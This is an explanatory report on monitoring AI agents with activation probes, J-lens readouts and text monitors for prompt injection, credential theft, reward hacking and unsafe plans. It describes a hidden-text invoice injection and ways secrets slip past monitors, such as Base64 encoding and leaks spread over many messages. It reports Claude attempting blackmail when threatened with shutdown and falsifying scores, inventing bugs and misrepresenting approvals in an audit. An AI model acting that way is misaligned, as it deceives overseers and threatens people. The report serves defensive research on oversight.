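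Dong and colleagues also investigated what their probes had detected. They wrote 128 possible explanations and put each one to the model as a two-way question at the start of its reasoning. They measured how closely the model's answers tracked both the probe's score and whether an injection was actually present. "Prompt-injection risk is present" didn't rank first for any of the eight models, and it ranked 87th for Gemma-4-31B. The best match for Qwen3-8B was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond."

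An exposure probe can therefore fire because the model has registered an instruction, even if the model doesn't treat it as an attack. For the three models that resisted attacks best, the top explanation was about injected instructions influencing the model's own plans, but three models are too few to show that this explains their resistance.

### What a near-perfect probe may have learned

Some probes, like those David and Fomin cite, pick up trigger words instead of recognising attacks. Researchers call this a shortcut. A probe can also learn a shortcut if every injected example has a banner across the screen and no clean example does, because it can then get a perfect score by detecting banners.

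*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a probe that did something very similar. The agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can read screenshots and worked through recorded web tasks. The researchers added a banner with a malicious instruction to some of the screenshots. A linear probe distinguished these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998, which looks good enough to deploy.

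The researchers then tested the same probe on three other kinds of banner with the same position and colour. One contained gibberish of the same length in the same font, one contained a harmless instruction, and one was a rectangle without text.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC for ranking the malicious banner above this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
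| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. It scored the malicious banner above the harmless instruction in 90% of matched pairs, so it may have had some sensitivity to meaning, but the researchers had only five harmless instructions to compare. They point out that their gibberish kept the attack text's punctuation and mix of capitals, so the probe may have learned how the attacks look. The test used only 20 recordings, so the plausible range for the 0.489 score is wide, from 0.327 to 0.647. Li and colleagues conclude that the original score doesn't show that the probe detects malicious content, but they don't claim to have shown that content has no effect on the score.

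When the injection was text in the page's structure or in a tool result, the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier that used four simple numbers, such as the length of the prompt, reached 1.000. One of these numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean copy, which is always zero for a clean prompt. A company would have no clean copy to compare, so it couldn't use this classifier as a detector. But the result means that a classifier could pass the test without any information about what the text said.

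The study covers one model and one benchmark, so it is unclear how far it undermines the much larger tests on AgentDojo. Dong and colleagues respond to the study. When they trained their probe on few examples, it did much better on familiar settings than on new ones, as a probe that relied on shortcuts would. The gap narrowed with more examples. This and the results on other benchmarks make it unlikely that their probes had merely memorised the wording of particular attacks.

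A probe could still be relying on a shortcut that works on every benchmark, such as treating any instruction in a tool result as an attack. In an accounts mailbox, this would cause constant false alarms, because honest suppliers regularly ask the reader to do things. Before trusting a probe there, the company should test it on genuine emails about changed bank details and on harmless text in the same white lettering as the attack.

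### Does the J-lens avoid this problem?

The J-lens isn't trained on labelled attacks, so it can't learn what they look like, as a probe can. The words it listed as Claude read manipulated search results, including "injection" and "fake", also suggest that Claude recognised the attack rather than just registering the instruction. A model that had only registered the instruction would have no obvious reason to be disposed to say "fake".

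But this is a single example in Anthropic's summary of the research, which doesn't report how often these words appear when Claude reads an injection, how often they appear when there isn't one, or whether Claude went on to follow the instruction. The word "fake" also appears for other reasons. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive. The J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" as Claude read the emails, and Anthropic takes this to mean that Claude had realized the scenario was artificial. An alarm that relied on "fake" might go off whenever an agent suspected it was being tested.

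### Predicting whether the agent will obey

A monitor can appear to predict commitment when it only detects exposure. Suppose a company tests one on 1,100 emails. The agent obeys an injection in 100 of them and resists one in another 100, and the remaining 900 are clean. The monitor detects injections perfectly but has no information about which ones the agent will obey. AUROC compares a random obeyed case with a random case from the other 1,000. In 90% of these comparisons, the other email is clean and the monitor ranks the pair correctly. In the remaining 10%, it is right half the time:

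AUROC = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95

Reporting only this number would make the monitor look excellent at predicting unsafe actions, even though its predictions would be no better than chance among the emails that contained injections.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, October 2026) describes a test that avoids this, called double stratification. The test separates exposure from commitment in both the training examples and the measurements. For exposure, it compares attacked cases in which the agent behaved safely with clean cases. For commitment, it compares attacked cases in which the agent obeyed the injected instruction with those in which it resisted, and the monitor may use only activations from before the agent's action.

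The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on 280 AgentDojo office tasks. The agent made an unsafe tool call in 141 of them and resisted the injection in 99, and the other 40 were clean. A probe trained in the usual way, to separate unsafe cases from all others, had an AUROC of 1.000 for exposure but 0.672 for commitment. It raised an alarm before all 141 unsafe actions, but also in all 99 cases where the agent resisted and in 18 of the 40 clean cases.

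Sinha then trained new probes using only attacked cases, and repeated the experiment on two other models.

| Model | Usual training: exposure | Usual training: commitment | Trained on attacked cases only: commitment | Text classifier, also trained on attacked cases: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

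Part of the improvement in the table comes from the stronger kind of probe that Sinha adopted along with the new training examples. With the original kind of probe, the new examples raised Qwen's score from 0.672 to 0.763. That smaller improvement still means that the activations contain some information about whether the agent will comply, up to two steps before it acts.

Mistral's figure of 0.282 means that its probe tended to score clean cases above attacks the agent resisted. Most of the "everything else" in Mistral's training set consisted of resisted attacks, so training favored detecting the agent's commitment to an injected instruction over detecting its exposure to one. The same training method can therefore produce probes that detect different things, depending on how often the agent gives in.

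In the last column, the text classifier, which counts words and word pairs in the visible text, predicted commitment about as well as the probe. This is evidence that activations give little special access to the agent's decision. When Sinha tested on user tasks absent from training, the probe scored slightly higher on Qwen (0.795 to 0.780) and clearly higher on Mistral (0.856 to 0.806), and the two tied on OLMo. The probe's clearest advantage was in detecting exposure.

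When asked directly, Qwen detected injections almost perfectly, but its predictions of whether it would obey them had an AUROC of only 0.615. A company that tested such a guard on attacked and clean emails would probably approve it, even though the guard would be close to useless for deciding which actions to hold.

The best probe's AUROC for commitment fell from 0.853 to 0.572 on four attack wordings that weren't in its training data, while the simpler probe stayed at 0.756 and the text classifier reached 0.794. These comparisons included only 33 unsafe actions, so the ranking could easily change.

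Sinha thinks the choice of training examples may also explain some discouraging earlier results. Fomin, David and LeVi found a pattern that separated constructed cases perfectly, but it appeared in none of the 342 cases in which the model then acted unsafely. Sinha found a broadly similar failure but did not reproduce the original experiment.

Sinha counts an action as unsafe if the agent calls a tool it had no reason to use for the task. If the invoice agent called the right payment tool with the wrong account number, the action would count as safe, even though this is one of the things the company most wants to prevent.

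### When the decision forms

None of Sinha's three models is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it acts. When such a model finishes reading, there may be no decision to detect. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October by rerunning the same episodes many times.

They replayed AgentDojo tasks exactly, up to the step where the agent first saw the injection. From each of these points, they let the agent finish the task eight times without written reasoning and four times with it. If the agent does the same thing in every rerun from a given point, the outcome was already settled once it had read the injection, but if it obeys in some reruns and resists in others, something later determined the outcome.

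Let p be the share of reruns from one starting point in which the agent complies, and p̄ the average of p over all starting points. The researchers measure how much was settled at reading time as:

V = variance of p between starting points ÷ p̄(1 − p̄)

Suppose the agent always complies from half the starting points and never from the other half. The variance of p is 0.25, and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so V is 1. If it instead complies 80% of the time from half of them and 20% of the time from the others, the variance falls to 0.09 and V falls to 0.36. V is also the largest share of the variation in outcomes, 36% in this second case, that a monitor can account for if it stops at the end of the email, whether it uses text or activations.

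For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. The share of starting points with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28% when the agent wrote out its reasoning. So without reasoning, the agent's response was nearly settled once it had read the injection, while with reasoning a good part of it was still undecided at that point.

This varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a V of only 0.52 even without reasoning, and the small model SmolLM3 had a V of 0.25 with or without reasoning. Reasoning didn't always make agents safer. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32%, but raised it from 62% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% on one of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

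The wording of the attack also mattered. On banking tasks, reasoning lowered V most when the injection was disguised as a message from the user, and hardly at all when it was an open command to ignore previous instructions. The agent wrote about the same amount in both cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that the disguised attack gives the agent two apparently legitimate requests to weigh, though they haven't tested this explanation. The white text in the invoice is an attack of the disguised kind, since it reads like a normal instruction to whoever is processing the payment.

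The researchers then took runs from the mixed starting points, cut the reasoning off partway through, and had the agent continue from there four times. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variation still unsettled at reading time, the first half for 55%, and the first 70% for 62%. These figures show no single moment of decision. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the figure changed little between 30% and 50% of the way through, then doubled by 70%.

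The agents often mentioned the injection early on. In the mixed banking cases, they did so in most runs that ended in compliance and nearly half of those that ended in resistance. An early mention is therefore a sign that the agent has seen the injection, but the agent may still comply or resist.

In one run, an injection told the agent to change the account password, and the agent obeyed without mentioning the instruction. Halfway through, its reasoning covered only the search for last month's bill and the thought that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. All six language models monitoring the reasoning gave a very low risk score, but the agent then changed the password, as it did in all four continuations from that point.

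Jia and colleagues found that activations did not reveal an agent's decision to comply or resist earlier than the text in any of the five settings they tested, contrary to the prediction they had written down before running the experiment. During the first fifth of the reasoning, probes and text classifiers did about equally well at telling compliant runs from resistant ones with the same starting point.

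### When to take a reading

The best time to check for exposure is after each tool result arrives, just before the agent starts to write. Dong and colleagues found the strongest signals around this point in the two models where they compared positions, and weaker ones after the agent had written its tool call. Taking one reading per tool result uses little compute and shows which email someone should examine.

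When to check for commitment depends on the agent's V, which a company can measure by rerunning test tasks, without access to activations. If V is close to 1, a reading taken before the agent writes may be enough. If V is low, that reading can at best rank emails by how dangerous they are, and the company needs to check again during the reasoning. Training a commitment probe for a low-V agent also takes more work, because a single run of a task doesn't give a dependable label. When the agents in Jia and colleagues' tests reasoned first, two runs of the same task gave the same result only 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

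The length of an agent's reasoning isn't known in advance, so a live monitor can't be set to check it at the 70% point. On banking tasks, the reasoning was typically 1,432 tokens long. The best language-model monitors did little better than chance after 512 tokens, but had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.82 after 1,024. Even these figures overstate how well a live monitor would do, because the researchers told the monitors what the injected instruction was.

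A more accurate method is to let copies of the agent continue from the current point and have a judge look at what they do. With four continuations and GPT-5 as the judge, this method came within 0.04 of the best possible score, and the judge didn't need to know which instruction was injected. The method would also have caught the password change. But every check requires four extra runs of the agent, and if the copies need to act over several turns, the company has to build a safe replica of its systems for them.

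The simplest check is to have another model judge each tool call after the agent has written it. In tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 identified malicious calls with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. A company that holds each call until it has been judged can still intervene, despite Jia and colleagues' objection that a check this late leaves no time to do so. The judges in these tests saw the tool result containing the injection as well as the call, so a judge for the invoice agent would need the full text of the email, including the white line.

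## Can a monitor see mishandled data, conflicting objectives or unsafe plans?

A company might want to know that its agent is about to send secret data to the wrong place, has conflicting objectives or is planning something unsafe. These problems are harder to locate than an injected instruction, which is a piece of text that someone can find. Monitors can often detect that a situation involves a password, a threat or a chance to cheat, but they are much worse at detecting what the agent will do.

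### What ordinary data-loss tools already catch

The company's own software gives the invoice agent the supplier records and can note which ones are confidential, so the company doesn't need activations to learn that the agent is handling bank details. The company wants to know whether those details are about to reach someone who shouldn't have them.

Ordinary data-loss tools can detect much of the mishandled data. They scan outgoing text for known secrets and for strings formatted like card numbers or login keys, and they can check the recipient against a list. *Phishing the agent*, by the identity-management software company Okta, describes a leak that such a tool should catch. Okta told an agent, running on a model without the usual safety restrictions, to fill in an inquiry form on a website. The agent pasted its entire store of passwords and access keys into the email address field.

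A tool that searches for known secrets misses them when the agent changes how they are written. Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, turns the password "key-4821" into "a2V5LTQ4MjE=". An agent could also reveal a password one character at a time, in messages that each look harmless.

| Question | Can ordinary tools answer it? | What activations might add |
|---|---|---|
| Is secret data in front of the agent? | Yes, if the company's software labels the data it supplies | Little |
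| Is a secret leaving in its original form? | Usually, by matching the outgoing text | An earlier warning |
| Is a secret leaving in disguise? | Often not | A warning that doesn't depend on the disguise |
| May this recipient have it? | Yes, if the company keeps a list | Little, because the tool call contains the address |

### A probe for stolen credentials

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested whether a probe could detect, before the agent writes anything, an attempt to extract credentials. In their setting, the agent's instructions contain passwords or keys it needs for its work, and an attacker's text arrives later.

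A password's activations can't reveal an attack that comes later in the prompt. A language model reads from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. The full paper of *Caught in the Act(ivation)* explains that its probe therefore reads the end of the prompt, where the activations can reflect both the password and the attacker's request for it. The abstract on the ICML conference's website says instead that the probe reads the credential positions.

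The probe measures how unusual those activations are. In each of eight late layers, it compares them with their averages over 500 harmless prompts:

distance = √(sum of ((activation − average) ÷ spread)²)

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how much that activation normally varies. If an activation averages 1 with a spread of 0.5, a reading of 2 is two spreads above the average and adds 4 to the sum. A small neural network turns the eight distances into one score.

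On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did much better than four methods that examine the agent's finished text.

| Method | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a known secret | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate match | 0.80 | 11% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 18% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 1.5% |

The probe also worked on requests for secrets in Base64 and other disguised forms that weren't in its training data. This makes sense because it takes its reading before the agent writes the disguised version.

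But a distance measures only how unusual a prompt is, so an unusual legitimate request could score as high as an attack. Chauhan and Revankar partly addressed this by including legitimate tool requests among their 1,000 harmless test prompts, and they warn against treating the results as deployment guarantees.

The test also compared prompts meant to obtain credentials with other prompts. It therefore measured something close to exposure to such prompts, so the monitor might also flag an agent that was about to refuse.

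A more basic problem for the invoice agent is that the system doesn't cover secrets an agent puts into tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot because many agents use credentials mainly in those calls. They suggest checking the contents of each call before it is sent, which a company can do without using the model's activations.

### Leaks spread over many messages

The same paper tests a monitor for passwords that leak a little at a time. After every reply, a small trained model scores how strongly the reply points to the real secret rather than 16 alternatives. The score, measured in bits, can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09. The monitor adds up the scores and blocks the reply when the total reaches a budget. In the main test the budget was 10 bits, so the monitor couldn't block anything before the third reply, however much the first two revealed.

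Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The monitor caught 90% of the attacks, on average at turn nine, and blocked no harmless conversations. LlamaGuard, which judged each turn separately, caught 12%, and exact matching caught none. The monitor missed early attacks that ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also start a new conversation to reset the total, unless the company keeps a record across sessions.

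This monitor reads the agent's replies, not its activations. The multi-turn result is therefore a reason to keep better records, which a deployer could do without the provider's help.

The paper also uses honeytokens, which are fake credentials planted as bait. If the agent can see one real key and three fakes, an attacker who extracts one at random gets a fake three times in four. A detector that recognises 99% of leaked fakes would therefore catch the theft about 74% of the time (0.75 × 0.99).

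The version of the system that needs no activations caught 71% of single-turn attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Adding the probe raised detection to 94% and the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. The gain in detection is substantial, but it comes from a controlled test with known credentials.

Personal data would be harder to protect this way. Passwords almost never belong in an outgoing message, but names and account numbers belong in many of the emails an accounts department sends. Sending the same bank details can be routine or a breach, depending on the recipient, so a rule about recipients would help more than another detector of bank details.

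### Blackmail as a word and as a plan

The best-known example of reading an agent's conflicting objectives is a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive. Emails in the test reveal that the executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens listed "leverage", "compromise" and the first part of "blackmail" as Claude read about the affair in the emails, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" as it read the shutdown notice. Just before Claude's turn to write, the list included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

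Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs (six versions of the test, 30 runs each), even though the "leverage" reading looks like a plan. An alarm triggered by "leverage" would have stopped an agent that was going to behave well. Runs of the same version begin with identical text, so a reading taken before Claude writes is the same for all 30 and can't distinguish those that will end badly.

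A model that won't blackmail anyone can still be disposed to say "blackmail", because any competent reader of these emails could tell that they create an opportunity for it. A model needs the concept to refuse because blackmail is wrong, just as it does to write the threat. Similarly, the invoice agent might produce "fraud" because it was about to commit fraud or because it had correctly spotted the white text.

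The readings suggest that Claude's activations contained both sides of the conflict between its own continued operation and the executive's decision, but they don't show which side would determine what Claude did.

Another experiment in the same paper measured conflict more directly. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the beginning of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, much more than when the reply chose Claude's preferred option or contained a factual error. Claude still argued for the imposed choice in 88% of cases. So a signal of conflict can be real and specific without visibly affecting what the model does, at least in short answers like these.

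### What happened when Claude stopped suspecting a test

The words "fake" and "fictional" in the readouts suggested that Claude had recognised the test. To find out whether this was partly why it behaved well, the researchers reran the test after removing the patterns for 28 such words or word fragments, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", at every token throughout the middle layers.

In 71% of the original runs, Claude said in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the removal, it said so in 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%), up from none.

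This is better evidence than the readings alone, because removing the patterns changed Claude's behaviour. It suggests that suspicion had been suppressing some blackmail. But suspicion wasn't the only restraint, since Claude still refused in the large majority of runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. Removing 28 patterns everywhere also puts a model into a state it doesn't reach in ordinary use, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in a real office.

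The true effect of suspicion could be larger. *No space like J space*, a LessWrong post, suggests that Claude may also have a more automatic sense of being tested, which this removal would leave in place. The result complicates validating monitors in staged scenarios, because an agent that recognises the staging may have different activations and behave differently from one doing real work.

### Misconduct in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

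Claude behaved well in the blackmail test, although the J-lens produced alarming words. In several cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model misbehaved. When it falsified its performance score, the J-lens listed "manipulation" and "realistic" over the sentence in which the model decided to edit the file.

Three other cases followed a similar pattern:

- Claude failed to find a bug in an operating system's code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared at the comma where its reasoning turned toward this plan, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before Claude had written any word connected with deception.
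- Claude had another agent approve its action, then used the approval as if a person had given it. The readout contained "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.
- A tool returned a wrong value, and Claude silently replaced it with the correct one. "Secret" appeared right after the wrong value arrived.

These readings are more persuasive than the ones from the blackmail test because they appeared at about the time of the misconduct. The invented bug case is especially relevant to a company that wants to stop an action, because the warning came before the text revealed the plan.

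But the researchers present these as individual cases, without an error rate. A company would need to know how often "manipulation" appears when an agent edits a score file for a good reason. Single words can also be misleading. In the silent replacement case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, when Claude had nothing to hide. The researchers attribute the word to Claude's instructions, which described tool calls as private.

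### Models trained to misbehave

The researchers also examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to cheat at coding tasks. The colleagues first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then taught it to use them through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Anthropic says the training led the model to write subtly sabotaged code. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chats but not in longer coding tasks.

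The test compared the model after each of these stages with an uncorrupted baseline, using 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program to check credit-card numbers. The researchers forced each reply to begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten in the J-lens readouts at that point. Many such words appeared in the corrupted versions' readouts, compared with almost none in the baseline's.

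Every version of the model received the same requests, so the situation can't explain the difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the model than the blackmail readings are. But the words had already appeared after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. They may indicate a readiness to cheat, or they may come from training on a lot of text about cheating. Either way, they describe the model in general rather than the program it is about to write.

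A clearer example is a second corrupted model, which was trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts at the start of replies to all kinds of requests, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the baseline model's readouts. They appeared only somewhat more often when a request touched on one of the biases.

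A signal like this could help a provider decide whether to release a model, but it would be much less useful for deciding which individual responses to block.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Cheating of this kind is called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines it as pursuing an unintended strategy that scores highly. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might change the tests instead.

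*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies models that people use, rather than corrupted ones. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' internals, examined the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three collections of agent tasks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks.

Those rates include behaviour that isn't necessarily dishonest. The behaviours Goodfire describes range from copying a remembered solution, which breaks the instructions, to recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests. An agent can reason about what the hidden tests contain and still solve the problem honestly.

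To find a signal, Goodfire used simple artificial coding examples. It averaged the activations for each of two groups of examples and subtracted one average from the other, a method called difference in means. The result is a direction in the activations along which the groups differ. Goodfire associates this direction with cheating, gaming a measurement and avoiding detection, and trained probes to detect the signal.

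Goodfire then searched text from the internet for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an AI system that hid information in its output to use later. These passages are good evidence that the direction represents the idea of cheating rather than some quirk of the coding examples. They also show that the direction can be active when the model is only reading about cheating, so the invoice agent might activate it by opening a newsletter about expense fraud.

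Goodfire claims that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they work well on data they weren't trained on. It wants developers to use the probes during training to stop bad runs and repair tasks that can't be solved honestly. False alarms do less harm here than when blocking payments, because stopping an honest training run wastes only some computing time.

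The high rates of reward hacking also make raw detection figures easy to misread. When 96% of runs contain reward hacking, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time. Comparing honest and dishonest runs of the same task would be more informative.

### Probes for incorrect tool calls

An agent can also do damage by mistake, for instance by paying €84,000 instead of €48,000. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can catch errors in tool calls. They gave each of 18 open-weight models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, 750 requests from a standard set of tool-use problems. A program classified every response as correct or as one of six kinds of error.

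Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, such as a call in the wrong format or to a tool that doesn't exist. It has trouble with a plausible but wrong value, because €84,000 passes the same checks as €48,000. A company would benefit most from a probe that caught this kind of error.

The researchers trained linear probes on activations from the last token of each finished call. They excluded models that got 20% or more of their calls wrong. For most of the remaining models, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 in most layers. It averaged about 0.06 higher for the 70-billion-parameter models than for models with around 8 billion. Probes on the middle and later layers worked best.

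Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others, with AUROCs above 0.75 for many models. In one version, the probes were trained on errors such as wrong values and missing information, and tested on errors such as invented tools. Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes detect a general property of incorrect calls. They may instead detect difficult requests, which would produce more errors of every kind. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same request would help to separate these explanations.

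Each test set was fairly small, with about 225 of the 750 requests, so a model with more than 80% accuracy would have made fewer than about 45 errors. The requests were also cleaner and shorter than most real agent tasks.

This timing is useful to a company because the call is complete but outside software hasn't yet carried it out. But Yeats and colleagues took their readings afterwards, by running the finished text through a second copy of the model. They did this because the fast software that generated the calls exposed only the model's last layer.

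Such a probe might not protect the company against the invoice attack. It learned to recognise calls that don't match the request. If the agent has accepted the new bank details, a call containing them is what the agent meant to write, and it matches the request even though the request is dishonest.

### Three negative results

Fomin, David and LeVi's *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* presents the strongest challenge to these monitors. It claims that a probe can perfectly separate dangerous-looking situations from harmless ones without detecting misconduct in either.

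Sinha reports that the direction in the activations that perfectly separated their constructed examples was absent from all 342 cases in which the reply had already begun and the model went on to act unsafely. It was also absent at 143 points just before the model's turn to write. Sinha also reports that their best probe for predicting future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801.

A probe's perfect score can mean very little. Imagine 100 scenarios in which an agent has access to a safe full of money and 100 in which it doesn't. A probe that detects the safe separates the two groups perfectly, even if no agent steals anything. The same probe would miss an agent stealing from a cash register, because there is no safe to detect.

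The blackmail readings would have caused false alarms. Fomin, David and LeVi's result is worse for a company that relies on the monitor, because their direction missed all 342 unsafe actions. Activations may still contain information about what a model will do. The AUROC of 0.801 was well above chance, as were the scores of Sinha's probes trained only on attacked cases, although a text classifier did about as well.

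Sinha also cites research in which no attacker was present and probes detected whether an agent needed to use a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. A probe for unsafe tool calls could therefore do well in a test by detecting that the agent was about to call a tool, safely or not.

The positive studies escape this criticism to different degrees.

| Evidence | What differed between the cases compared | Could the situation alone explain it? |
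|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Revankar's credential probe | Whether the prompt sought credentials | Yes |
| Blackmail readings | No comparison, since no unaltered run ended in blackmail | Yes |
| Readings from the Opus 4.6 audit | No comparison, only separate cases | Perhaps, though the timing points to the misconduct |
| Models trained to misbehave | The model's training, with the same requests | No, but the signal describes the model, not one action |
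| Goodfire's direction | The content of artificial coding examples | Yes for how Goodfire found it; its claims about real runs need a same-task comparison |
| Yeats and colleagues' error probes | Whether the finished call was correct | Partly, if harder requests cause more errors |

Yeats and colleagues come closest to what a company needs, because their labels depend on what the model wrote. They study honest mistakes, which are probably easier to define and check than dishonest plans. The most striking evidence on conflicting objectives and unsafe plans is still individual cases that researchers interpreted afterwards.

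### What "intent" may claim

Anthropic writes that the word "realistic" likely reflects Claude's intent to make the false scores look plausible. This interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on knowing that Claude was falsifying scores at the time, and a monitor that has to act in advance doesn't have that information.

A J-lens readout of "fraud" is evidence only that the model is disposed to say the word. A high probe score is evidence that the activations resemble those from examples someone labelled as fraud. Researchers can claim that the activation pattern influences the model's action only if changing the pattern changes the action. They can claim that it predicts the action only if it differs between runs that start from the same situation but end in different actions.

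A signal labelled "intent" should pass both tests, and none of the results above does. The removal experiment in the blackmail scenario comes closest to passing the first, but it removed the patterns for the model suspecting that it was being tested, so it supports the label "suspects a test" much better than "intends blackmail".

Describing activations in full sentences makes it even easier to claim too much. Sinha used a system that writes such descriptions, then sorted them into thirteen categories of security risk and one for harmless work. The categories predicted unsafe actions no better than chance (AUROC 0.543). In one case, the user asked about a yoga class, and an injected instruction made the agent send an email. One description of the agent's activations mentioned a warning about an incomplete task, and it was categorized as harmless work. Other descriptions from this case and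 a similar one mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which appeared in neither the task nor the attack.

For the invoice agent, an accurate label would be something like "fraud-related words appeared while the agent was changing the supplier's account number". The clerk could respond by phoning the supplier. The label "the agent intends to commit fraud" would lead to the same phone call, but it would also imply that the agent was guilty, when the agent might only have recognised the white text as attempted fraud.

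## When is a score reliable enough to raise an alarm?

A company has to choose the threshold at which the software holds a payment. Most of the results so far use AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a particular threshold. AUROC gives every safe case equal weight, but a company that can tolerate few false alarms cares mainly about the safe cases with the highest scores.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every unsafe task at the false-alarm rate a company accepts. Suppose every unsafe task scores above 92% of safe tasks and below the other 8%, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the company accepts alarms on at most 5% of safe tasks, the threshold has to lie among the top 5% of safe scores, which is above the score of every unsafe task.

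*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction, with an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction.

### What to settle before choosing a threshold

Gao argues that judging a probe as an alarm requires first specifying eight things, which the paper calls the fields of a contract. The last column of the table gives each one for the invoice agent.

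| Field | What it settles | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the alarm predicts | The agent will change the account number as the email instructs |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at the same moment | The email, the agent's reasoning and earlier tool results |
| Identity | Which cases are too alike to appear in both training and test data | All emails built on the same attack |
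| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | Before the software changes the record |
| Unit | What one alarm counts against | One invoice, from email to payment |
| Comparator | Which rival monitor the probe has to beat | A language model reading the same text |
| Calibration | Which cases and which rule set the threshold | Genuine invoices that the probe never trained on |
| Cost | What the monitor and its alarms cost | Computing time, the clerk's time and late payments |

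A result holds only for the fields it was measured with. For example, the company can't work out from a false-alarm rate per step how many invoices the monitor will hold.

Gao also distinguishes three levels of claim. The lowest, representation accessibility, requires only that a probe rank new cases well. The next, restricted predictive value, also requires the probe to improve on a competent monitor that sees the same text at the same time. The highest, alarm-policy validity, requires a threshold fixed beforehand on separate data, a false-alarm rate that stays within its limit on new cases, and enough unsafe test cases to show that the monitor catches them. Most of the probe results described so far support only the lowest level.

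### False alarms over a whole task

An agent that takes ten steps gives its monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is p at each safe step and the steps are independent, a safe task of n steps passes without an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n. The rest raise at least one:

false-alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. It is 23% for five steps and 64% for twenty.

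Real steps are rarely independent, because an oddly worded email stays in the agent's context for the rest of the task. The alarm rate per task can therefore range from 5%, if the alarms always fall on the same few tasks, to 50%, if no two ever fall on the same task. A company can't work out the task rate from the step rate, however many single steps it collects. Gao instead takes the highest score from each safe task and uses those scores to set the threshold, which covers the whole task without assuming anything about how its steps are related.

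### How many safe tasks a threshold needs

Suppose a company runs the monitor on m safe tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score it sees. The threshold is too low if more than 5% of all safe tasks would score above it. For that to happen, every one of the m tasks must have come from the lower-scoring 95%, and the chance of this is at most 0.95^m. To keep the chance of such a mistake to 5%, the company needs 0.95^m to be no more than 0.05, which takes 59 tasks. In general, for a false-alarm limit α and an accepted chance of error δ:

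m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Limiting the false alarm rate to 10% takes 29 safe tasks, a 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995, each with a 5% chance of error.

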